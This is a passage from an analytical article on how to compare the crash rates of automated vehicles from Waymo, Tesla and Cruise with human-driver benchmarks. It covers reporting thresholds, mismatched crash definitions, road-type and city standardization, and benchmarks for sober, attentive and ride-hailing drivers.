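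They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Following the checklist's advice to err against the machine, they counted every maybe as a yes, so 22% of the incidents were possibly reportable. The share was 72% for crashes in which one vehicle hit another side-on and 7% for backing crashes, and it rose with the automated vehicle's speed. A properly working screen should produce this kind of pattern.

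The ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40) is based on 64 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars and about 900,000 police-reported crashes of human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both sides exclude freeways.

Waymo's rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower than the human rate, with an interval from 68% to 89%. That figure leaves out 7 Waymo crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all 7 involved injuries, and the human crashes of unknown severity did too, the reduction would be about 75%.

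The results varied a good deal by city:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | Waymo, injury crashes per million | Humans, injury crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.39 | 1.73 |
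| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Austin's result rests on two crashes, too few to show anything. Waymo seems to do much better in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but human drivers in the two areas have almost the same rate of injury crashes. The rate of human crashes with no recorded injury is much higher in Phoenix, at about 3.3 per million miles compared with 1.1 in San Francisco.

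Phoenix has three times as many minor crashes on record but no more injuries, probably because a larger share of its minor crashes get into police records, partly due to Arizona's $300 threshold. Thresholds can't explain all the variation between cities, since Los Angeles and San Francisco have the same one, yet Los Angeles records about twice as many of these crashes per mile. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's reduction is between about 75% and 81% in all three large cities, although those figures are based on only 14 crashes. Much of the apparent variation between cities may therefore come from how people and police report crashes.

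### How far to trust the screening

The IIHS method depends on three people's opinions, which Teoh and colleagues say may be the study's main limitation. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions, and a phrase like "sustained minor damage" can mean many things.

The researchers checked their judgments against the federal record, looking for any mention of police involvement, such as an investigation. They found one for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest, so their judgments are clearly related to police involvement. They also infer from these figures that the police heard about fewer of the crashes than the coding implies, which would make their result conservative.

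That inference is doubtful. Sixteen percent of 577 is about 92 crashes, and adding the police-involved crashes from the other two groups brings the total to about 180, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If they had counted crashes by police involvement, and Waymo's share had grown in proportion, the 68% reduction would have been about 64%. But police may be more likely to come when a driverless car is blocking the road, so police involvement isn't a perfect test either.

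A better reason for confidence is that the coders would have had to make a very large number of mistakes to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. Counting only the definite yeses leaves 25 Waymo crashes, a reduction of 88%. Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate. For that to be the true count, the coders would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they set aside, or 45%. They certainly misjudged some crashes, but an error rate that high is hard to believe when so many of the dismissed crashes were slow-speed bumps.

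However, Teoh and colleagues call this method unsustainable. Three researchers can read several hundred descriptions, but NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect monthly mileage, standardized damage codes, and injury ratings on the scale that police use.

### Tesla's airbags and everyone else's tow trucks

The raw records make Waymo's system look less safe than it is. Tesla's comparison overstates the safety of FSD (Supervised), which drives while a human watches, ready to take over.

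Using reports sent by its cars, Tesla counts a crash as major mainly when an airbag or a similar single-use restraint deploys. It uses much the same standard in *Article 39*, its dashboard of evidence for European regulators. For its "U.S. average", Tesla instead counts the vehicles in a federal sample of crashes from which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Many crashes that disable a car without setting off an airbag therefore count against the average driver but not against FSD.

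Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out the mismatch in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), shortly after Tesla published its current method. He could tell the direction of the resulting bias but not its size. Tesla executives had said that cars using FSD were ten times safer than human drivers, based on figures that combined FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. In May 2026, Reuters published an analysis by Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, who counted only airbag crashes on both sides. He estimated that Teslas using the two systems went about three times as far between such crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed.

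That is a change in the rate ratio from 0.1 to about 0.33, or from 90% fewer crashes to 67% fewer. Tesla's original method would make a fleet of average cars with average drivers look about three times safer than average.

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison and lowered its claim to seven times, but it kept the mismatched outcomes. If the distortion is still about threefold, correcting for it would reduce the claim to a little over two times. Benedetti cautioned that even the threefold figure doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because Tesla's method has several other flaws. Reuters reports, for instance, that Tesla's cars are much newer than average and that drivers can choose when to use FSD.

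Tesla says it considered three federal databases and chose the tow-away sample as the closest match to its own major collisions. Another database covers all police-reported crashes, but about 72% of those in 2023 involved only property damage, which Tesla considered too minor to compare. The third covers only fatal crashes, which are too severe. Tesla also says it wanted to process the data as little as possible to avoid introducing bias.

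This argument fails if the tow-away sample can be narrowed, and according to Reuters, the same federal data show which crashes involved an airbag. Picking out the airbag crashes is the kind of simple selection that Scanlon and colleagues recommend, and it needs far less guesswork than most of the corrections in Waymo's analysis.

Tesla also mentions, correctly, that many human crashes go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are in its U.S. average. But this effect is too small to cancel the mismatch. Even if tow-away crashes went unreported as often as injury crashes do, the correction would be a factor of 1.47, while the mismatch distorts the comparison by a factor of about three.

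The error also affects Tesla's other benchmarks. Tesla has no national count of minor collisions that matches its definition, so it multiplies the U.S. average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. If the major collision rate is three times too high, so is the minor one. This calculation appears to be the source of Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which journalists have compared unfavorably with its robotaxis' record. On a like-for-like basis, the distance might be closer to 700,000 miles, and the robotaxis would compare even worse.

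Tesla regards a different comparison, between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually, as its strongest. Both groups have the same sensors and the same definition of a crash, so the airbag problem disappears, but the way Tesla assigns crashes to each group becomes more important.

### Five seconds or thirty

Drivers often take over from FSD just before a crash, sometimes because the system is about to cause one. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds beforehand. The company says this allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control.

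Koopman objects that people can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and notes that the federal order uses 30 seconds. NHTSA defended the longer window in its May 2026 notice, saying it allows for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which is in control.

The federal 30-second window isn't obviously right for calculating a crash rate, though, because NHTSA is looking for defects and can tolerate collecting some irrelevant crashes. If a driver switches FSD off, drives normally for 25 seconds, then runs a red light and crashes, the crash is weak evidence about the software, but the federal window includes it. A five-second window would exclude it but would also miss some crashes in which FSD created the danger.

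The choice of window can matter twice in Tesla's comparison of its own cars, because a crash ten seconds after the driver takes over doesn't count against FSD and presumably counts against manual driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Teslas have 40 crashes with FSD and 60 without it over equal distances. If 10 of the 60 happened between five and 30 seconds after someone switched FSD off, extending the window from five to 30 seconds would make the totals 50 each and eliminate the one-third reduction. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real number. Tesla could settle most of the argument by publishing its results for several windows, a sensitivity analysis of the sort the checklist recommends.

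Tesla's count may miss some crashes altogether because it depends on the car sending data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the damage was so severe. There are probably too few of these to change the overall rate of airbag crashes much, but they would matter a great deal for any claim about deaths, which Tesla doesn't report separately.

Federal records can't fill these gaps. Under the amended order, a tow alone triggers a report for a driverless car but not for a supervised system like FSD, so outsiders can't count FSD's tow-away crashes and compare them with Tesla's U.S. average. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential. Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who also signed the letter, asked whether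 NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or its five-second window. When Reuters presented its findings to NHTSA, the agency referred questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

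## Did the AI and the humans work in the same conditions?

A comparison of crash rates can mislead if one side drove easier miles, even when it uses the right crashes and the right miles. Freeways have no traffic lights, pedestrians or left turns across traffic, so people generally crash less often per mile on them than on city streets. In the invented figures below, a driving system crashes more often than human drivers on both kinds of road.

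| | System: million miles | System: crashes | System: rate | Humans: million miles | Humans: crashes | Humans: rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 90 | 108 | 1.2 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| City streets | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 70 | 280 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| All roads | 100 | 158 | 1.58 | 100 | 310 | 3.1 | 0.51 |

The system is 20% worse on freeways and 25% worse in the city, yet its overall crash rate is 49% lower. It drives 90% of its miles on freeways, while people drive only 30% of theirs there. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it is an extreme case of confounding. (Medical software that reads mostly easy scans can beat doctors in the same way.)

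One remedy is to compare the two sides road by road. Another is direct standardization, which produces a single figure by giving both sides the same mix of roads:

standardized human rate = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Each m is the system's mileage on one kind of road, and each r is the human crash rate there. In the invented example, people driving the system's mix of roads would have 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. The system's rate of 1.58 is 22% higher.

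### Autopilot's freeway miles

Tesla's old safety reports compared crash rates with and without Autopilot, but the driving conditions differed. From July 2018 to March 2021, Teslas using Autopilot had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted for road type, which reduced the difference to 10%.

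Tesla didn't publish its mileage by type of road, so Goodall took the missing numbers from other studies. Researchers at MIT had recorded a small group of cars, nearly all of them Teslas, and found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. In another study, which used cameras in the cars of 3,500 American drivers, the more serious crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it.

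In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without it, so the Autopilot rate was 51% lower. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, and the crash rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high. If r is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, then 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9, so r is about 22.3. Americans drive about 28% of their miles on freeways, according to the camera study. If Autopilot were used on that mix of roads, its crash rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3, or about 39. The manual rate hardly changes, because manual driving already had nearly that mix. After the adjustment, the Autopilot rate is only 22% lower than the manual one. In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted Autopilot rate was slightly higher than the manual one.

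The average of 10% depends heavily on the factor of 2.01. Tesla said it counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and in the camera study such crashes were about as common on freeways as elsewhere. Using that ratio would preserve Autopilot's whole advantage, but it comes from only about nine crashes. In Tesla's own 2025 figures for manual driving, airbag crashes were about 3.5 times as common per mile off the highway as on it. Using 3.5 in Goodall's method would make Autopilot's crash rate about a third higher than the manual rate. That calculation mixes data from different years and different definitions of a highway, so it isn't a good estimate either. Still, road type alone could plausibly account for the entire difference Tesla reported.

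Goodall also adjusted for age. Nearly half of the Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 55 and 74, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the group that crashes most. If Tesla drivers had the same age mix as American drivers overall, their crash rates would have been about 11% higher. Goodall used the same age mix for Autopilot and manual driving, so this adjustment matters only when comparing Teslas with other cars.

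In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports to combine manual driving with and without active safety features into one group. The combined rate should lie between the two separate rates, but *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that it was higher than both in 8 of 11 quarters. For the first quarter of 2021, the manual benchmark rose from 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features to 101.6 for the combined group, and Autopilot's apparent advantage rose from 51% to 79%.

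Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and events in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall found this hard to reconcile with the new rates. They looked as if cars without active safety features had done most of the manual driving, even though automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive and few drivers turn such features off. Tesla may have omitted some of the driving with active safety features, but Goodall couldn't tell from the published figures.

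### Tesla's newer figures, road by road

In its evidence dashboard for European regulators, Tesla compares FSD (Supervised) with manual driving on each class of road separately. The figures below cover major collisions, mostly those that set off an airbag, in North America from January to October 2025. All the manually driven cars have active safety features.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Reduction |
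|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access (mostly residential) | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Across all roads combined, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving, partly because FSD was used more on highways. Over the same mileage and mix of roads as FSD, the manually driven cars would have had about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, so the standardized reduction is 49%. Most of the difference remains after this adjustment, which was not the case for Autopilot.

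Driving conditions can differ greatly even on the same class of road. Tesla says its comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or how complex the situation is, such as whether it involves unprotected turns or construction zones. It acknowledges that these factors could influence when drivers choose FSD, and says the results are "not … causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tesla checked the data for several months with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, but accurate data can still have this kind of bias.

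Tesla also ran tests on fixed routes in six European cities and split the results by weather and time of day. The results show how FSD performed in rain or darkness on those routes, but not whether ordinary drivers in North America used it on easier trips.

### When the driver chooses

When a driver turns the system off before a difficult stretch of road, the miles and risk of that stretch count as manual driving. Goodall notes that drivers often turned Autopilot off to change lanes or to prepare to leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla still counts a crash against the system if it happens within five seconds of the driver taking over, but not if it happens later in a difficult stretch of manual driving.

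Suppose that on one class of road, both FSD and human drivers crash 0.5 times per million miles in easy conditions and 2 times in hard ones. Drivers use FSD for trips that are 95% easy and 5% hard, while manual trips are 70% easy and 30% hard:

FSD: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575

Manual: 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.95

FSD appears to reduce crashes by 39%, although it makes no difference within either condition. That is almost as large as the reduction Tesla reports on local access roads.

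The 69% fewer collisions on arterials are harder to explain this way. Even if 30% of manual miles were hard and drivers never used FSD on them, the hard miles would have to be over eight times as dangerous as the easy ones to produce that gap. The arterial figure comes from only 29 FSD collisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 78% fewer. At 55%, the hard miles would still need to be about five times as dangerous. Drivers' choices may therefore explain much, but not all, of Tesla's results.

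The bias could also favor manual driving. If people turn FSD on when they are tired, for instance, they drive manually in their more alert hours. Assigning trips to FSD or manual driving at random would remove both kinds of bias.

### Matching the mix of cities

Passengers can't turn off a robotaxi's automation on a difficult street, but the company decides where its cars operate. Teoh and colleagues combined four cities in their IIHS study, and Waymo's miles were distributed very differently across them than human drivers' miles. Phoenix had 56% of Waymo's miles and 43% of human drivers' miles, San Francisco had 32% and 12%, and Los Angeles had 10% and 41%.

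Standardizing the comparison means multiplying the human crash rate in each city by Waymo's mileage there, then adding up the results. The total is the number of crashes that human drivers would have had with Waymo's mix of cities.

| City | Waymo, million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at human rates | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 131 | 31 |
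| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 21 | 6 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 50.0 | 3.84 | 192 | 64 |

The mix of cities doesn't explain Waymo's result. The standardized ratio is 64 ÷ 192 = 0.33, compared with 0.32 before. Waymo drove disproportionately in Phoenix, where the police record many crashes, and in San Francisco, where they record few, so the two effects nearly cancel. Matching the year as well as the city gives 206 expected crashes and a ratio of 0.31. For injury crashes alone, matching the cities changes the reduction from 81% to 80%.

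A national benchmark could be very misleading, though. According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo's researchers compared the 50 most populous US urban areas and found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A robotaxi company could look much better or worse than the national average depending on which of those cities it operated in.

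### Square by square

Streets within a city also differ. Robotaxis go where passengers want rides, often in busy commercial areas, while human mileage includes more residential driving. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), whose writers all worked for Waymo, standardized the human rate across map cells of about 1.3 square kilometers, using the same formula as above with cells in place of road types. For each cell, it divided the number of vehicles in human crashes in 2022 by the estimated human mileage. It then weighted these rates by each cell's share of the 21.9 million driverless miles Waymo had driven up to June 2024.

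Adjusting for where Waymo's cars drove raised the police-reported crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The rate for injury crashes rose by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles. So Waymo's cars spent more time than the average driver in places where people crash often, and a plain city average would have understated the risk they faced.

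The method Waymo used to raise its own benchmark can also lower it, which should ease some of the suspicion that such an adjustment invites. It lowers the benchmark for Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which were mainly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with relatively few crashes. An earlier fleet of Waymo minivans, confined to the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, needed almost no correction. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

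The adjustment accounts for only part of the reductions that Waymo now reports. Dividing Waymo's current injury benchmarks by the 2024 multipliers lowers the reduction from 90% to 86% in San Francisco, from 71% to 66% in Phoenix and from 65% to 54% in Los Angeles. The lower figures are approximate because Waymo's routes have changed since 2024.

The cells have weaknesses too. The federal mileage data lack detailed traffic counts for many local roads, and police sometimes record a crash in the wrong place. A cell where people mostly use small streets could look more dangerous than it is if its crashes were recorded but much of its traffic wasn't. Chen and colleagues point out that large cells can also blur differences between streets, which would usually make the adjustment too small. The net effect of these errors is unknown.

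### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The figure from Teoh and colleagues for human drivers on surface streets, which includes fatal crashes, is 1.28, less than a fifth of Waymo's.

Waymo's figure includes the factor of 1.47 for unreported injury crashes and the location weighting. The table removes both, using the 2024 weights.

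| | Waymo's benchmark | Without the underreporting factor | Also without location weighting | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 3.31 | 1.28 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.26 | 1.75 |

The two corrections account for about half of the San Francisco figure, but without them it is still 2.6 times what Teoh and colleagues found. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark without the corrections is lower than theirs, so its method doesn't inflate human crash rates everywhere.

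The difference in period explains a little more of the gap. Chen and colleagues used crash data from 2022, when the San Francisco rate reported by Teoh and colleagues was 1.40. That rate fell to 1.09 in 2024, when the recorded human mileage jumped by 29% but the number of injury crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the mileage data or a change in how the state reports it. Using 2022 alone reduces the gap to a factor of about 2.4.

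Geography probably explains most of that gap. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark for San Francisco County, which is essentially the city. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, because federal mileage figures are reported by urban area. The 2022 rates for all police-reported crashes, with no underreporting factor or location weighting, show a similar gap, at 5.86 for the county and 2.55 for the urban area. In Phoenix, where the two studies cover more similar areas, the rates are 4.31 and 4.21.

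If the county had a tenth of the urban area's surface-street mileage, the rate elsewhere in the area would have to be about 1.2 injury crashes per million miles to give the overall rate of 1.40. That would be just over a third of the county's 3.31, which seems plausible for suburbs around a dense city, but neither study publishes the figures needed to check it. Missing crashes could also explain some of the gap. California's crash records often lack coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues had to match many crashes to the urban area by place name, and any they missed would make their human rate too low. The published data don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from geography and how much from errors like this.

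The choice of benchmark matters most for the number of crashes Waymo says it has avoided. San Francisco accounts for about 498 of those 841 crashes. If the benchmark there were 1.88, the wider area's rate with the usual correction for underreporting, the total avoided would fall to about 443, and the overall reduction would be 71% instead of 82%. That benchmark is probably too low for a fleet that drives so much in the dense parts of the city, so the true values are probably higher than 443 and 71%.

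Both approaches still show a large reduction within San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' data show 76% fewer injury crashes, though that figure is based on only five Waymo crashes. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with their uncorrected human rate of 1.28 still gives a 48% reduction. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that the police may never hear about.

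### Night, rain and fast roads

People crash more often per mile at night, when robotaxis do a lot of their driving. Chen and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's San Francisco miles were between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% of human miles in 2016, the latest year for which they had hourly figures. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's hours would raise the human benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes.

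Waymo's published results don't include this correction, so they probably understate its advantage slightly, at least in San Francisco. Simply multiplying the time correction by the location correction would be wrong, since busy districts may also be where people drive late at night. In a July post, Waymo (2026) described research that uses detailed traffic data to map when and where people drive. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a new source of human mileage data to build benchmarks by hour and day.

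Bad weather could bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. As of 2024, its cars stopped driving when fog, rain or blowing sand became too heavy, while the human benchmark covers all weather. But only 5% of the human crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on wet roads, so even if Waymo had never driven on a wet road, removing those crashes would lower the benchmark by only about 5%. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so snow doesn't bias the comparison, but the results don't show how the cars would handle it.

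Speed limits may matter more. In the same data, 20% of human crashes were on surface roads with limits above 45 miles an hour, and none of Waymo's were. Nobody has matched the mileage by speed limit. A harsh test is to delete all the human crashes on those faster roads but keep all the human miles, which lowers Waymo's reduction in police-reportable crashes from 68% to about 60%.

Freeways will become a bigger concern as Waymo drives on them more. Waymo's headline results exclude freeway driving from both its own data and the human benchmark, and the company plans to report it separately once it has enough miles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have already calculated separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in several urban areas. Combining the two kinds of road without adjustment would risk repeating the problem with Tesla's Autopilot reports.

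### Matching crashes instead of miles

When human mileage is missing, researchers can instead compare automated and human-driven vehicles that crashed in similar conditions. The best-known example, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), covered about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some form of automation and about 35,000 of human-driven ones. In most of the situations studied, vehicles with automated driving systems appeared less likely to crash than human-driven ones. But they appeared 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely during a turn.

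These figures aren't crash rates, because the study had no mileage for each condition. Suppose automated cars drive 20% of their miles at dawn or dusk, and people drive 5%. If both crash equally often per mile at every hour, the odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are still 4.75 times as high for the automated cars (0.20/0.80 divided by 0.05/0.95). So a result like 5.25 could reflect poor performance in low light, or just a larger share of driving at those hours.

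Matching doesn't fix differences in reporting either, so any situation that produces many scrapes will look especially dangerous for automated cars. Matched crashes can still suggest which situations deserve a closer look, but to show that automated cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers in those situations, we need to know how many miles each drove in them.

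## Which drivers and which cars should be the yardstick?

A human crash rate from the right streets at the right hours still averages over very different people and cars. It includes drivers who are drunk, sleepy, texting or newly licensed, and cars too old to have automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* reported that an estimated 20% of drivers in fatal US crashes in 2024 were impaired by alcohol. Whether these drivers and cars belong in the benchmark depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

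| Human benchmark | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the area | Would crashes fall if the system took over a cross-section of today's driving? | The average includes illegal and reckless driving |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the system drive as well as a person who is driving properly? | Few records show how far people drive in this state |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Is a robotaxi safer than a car ordered with a driver? | Crash counts differ widely between sources |
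| Drivers of recent cars | Does the advantage come from the software or from the newer car? | People who own new cars may drive differently |

Waymo's headline figures and the IIHS study use all drivers as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues see value in that benchmark partly because it is simple and quick to calculate. The other benchmarks need information that police records and government mileage estimates lack.

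### Taking drunk drivers out of the average

Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles and account for 20% of the vehicles in serious crashes. The 2% has to be an assumption, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Waymo's benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, or 21 per 100 million:

Impaired: 4.2 crashes in 2 million miles = 2.1 per million

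Sober: 16.8 crashes in 98 million miles = 0.171 per million

The sober rate is 18% below the average. Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so comparing them with sober drivers lowers the reduction only from 95% to 94%. But a system that had 15% fewer serious crashes than the average driver would have 4% more than a sober one.

In general, if impaired drivers have a share *c* of the crashes and a share *m* of the miles:

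sober rate = average rate × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − m)

Impaired drivers' unknown mileage affects the sober crash rate less than their share of crashes does. If they accounted for 20% of crashes and 1% of miles, the sober rate would be 19% below average. Raising their share of miles to 5% would put it 16% below average, while raising their share of crashes to 30%, with miles still at 1%, would put it 29% below. The share of crashes is uncertain too, because NHTSA had alcohol test results for only 36% of the drivers in 2024's fatal crashes.

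NHTSA also attributes 30% of traffic deaths to crashes involving drunk driving, but using that figure to build a sober benchmark would be a mistake because it includes deaths in crashes where a drunk driver hit a sober one. Drunk drivers hit robotaxis too, so a fair benchmark has to include the crashes in which they hit sober drivers.

Correcting for time of day further complicates the choice, because matching robotaxis' late hours raises the benchmark crash rate partly by adding drunk drivers. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) reports that the rate of alcohol impairment among drivers in fatal crashes was three times as high at night as during the day.

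### How often attentive drivers crash

Distraction is much more common than drunkenness, so the missing mileage matters a great deal here. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, estimated that mileage from the same camera study that supplied the road-type adjustment for Autopilot. Analysts had labeled what drivers were doing in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving, which stand in for mileage.

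Drivers were distracted in 68% of the crashes and 52% of the samples, which puts the undistracted crash rate 34% below average. The gap would be 45% if the true share of distracted driving were 42%, and 17% if it were 62%.

Goodall then estimated the crash rate of a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Such driving made up about 18.7% of the total but only 12.3% of crashes. The model driver had 13.5 crashes per million miles, a third fewer than the average of 20.2. Nearly all of that difference came from attention, since excluding drunk driving alone lowered the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1. Many of these crashes were low-speed bumps that did no damage, and alcohol plays a larger part in fatal crashes. People may also be less likely to drive drunk in a car that is filming them.

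Lowering Waymo's injury-crash benchmark by a third, from 3.77 to 2.51 per million miles, would change its reduction from 82% to 73%. People with a child in the back seat crashed even less than the model driver, at half that driver's rate and a third of the average, and against them Waymo's reduction would be 47%. These figures are rough because the gap between careful and average drivers may be wider for injury crashes than for minor collisions.

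Waymo researchers object that drivers who put down their phones often find another distraction, so preventing one bad habit doesn't make someone a model driver. That is a good reason not to expect a phone ban to cut crashes by a third, but it is a weaker objection to Goodall's rate, which comes from driving in which analysts saw none of the bad habits. A bigger problem may be that people choose when to look away. If they put their phones down in heavy traffic, their attentive miles are harder than average, and Goodall's method understates how much attention helps.

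### A simulated driver who never looks away

Waymo avoids the need for mileage data by simulating an attentive driver in the moments before a crash. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared it with Waymo's software in 16 situations from the company's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. In each, another road user did something unexpected and the simulated driver had to respond.

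Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and the attentive model avoided 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. All four authors worked for Waymo. The company first released the paper in 2022, so the results describe software that is now several years old.

The difference is only two avoided collisions, and the test covers only the last moments before impact. Scanlon and colleagues gave the model the same speed and approach as Waymo's software until an emergency maneuver became necessary. If the software had slowed down early because a car was edging into the junction, the model also started from that lower speed. A real attentive driver might have arrived faster, so the test may understate the software's advantage. The test also leaves out emergencies that the software might create and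 an attentive person would not.

The attentive driver isn't a fixed standard either. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo sets how demanding its model of this driver is by choosing a response time, which is similar to choosing a percentile of human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no human is always this attentive. The model is useful for checking how software reacts in an emergency, but it can't be used to calculate a crash rate per mile.

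### Ride-hailing drivers

Many people who order a robotaxi could have ordered a car with a driver instead. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI), describes an attempt to measure how often those drivers crash. UMTRI worked with Virginia Tech and General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise. GM and Cruise supported the study, and Cruise used the result to judge its own cars.

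The researchers put instruments in cars that ride-hailing drivers used in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives the result as 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, set data from that study beside other San Francisco fleets:

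| Fleet | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human Uber drivers | 139.0 | 15.5 |
| Ride-hailing study, larger fleet | 5.4 | 36.2 |
| Ride-hailing study, smaller fleet | 0.4 | 50.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.5 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless service | 0.3 | 63.9 |

Cruise's driverless pilot crashed 3.8 times as often as the Uber drivers but 10% less often than the drivers behind the 64.9 benchmark. Both benchmarks describe people driving passengers around San Francisco. The most likely reason they differ is that the Uber figure comes from data filed with a state regulator, while the study behind the 64.9 figure used instruments that picked up bumps drivers might never report.

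The benchmark of 64.9 crashes per million miles is also higher than the rate in either of the study's own fleets. Each fleet's instruments missed some crashes, so Cruise developed a statistical model to estimate the total. Such a correction is reasonable, but Cruise had an interest in a high benchmark. The rate for more severe crashes is more trustworthy because the two fleets' instruments agreed about them, so no correction was needed. There were 66 of these crashes, or 11.8 per million miles.

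None of these figures shows whether ride-hailing drivers are safer than other drivers. Finding out would require installing the same instruments in the cars of a sample of ordinary San Francisco drivers.

### How much of the advantage is the car?

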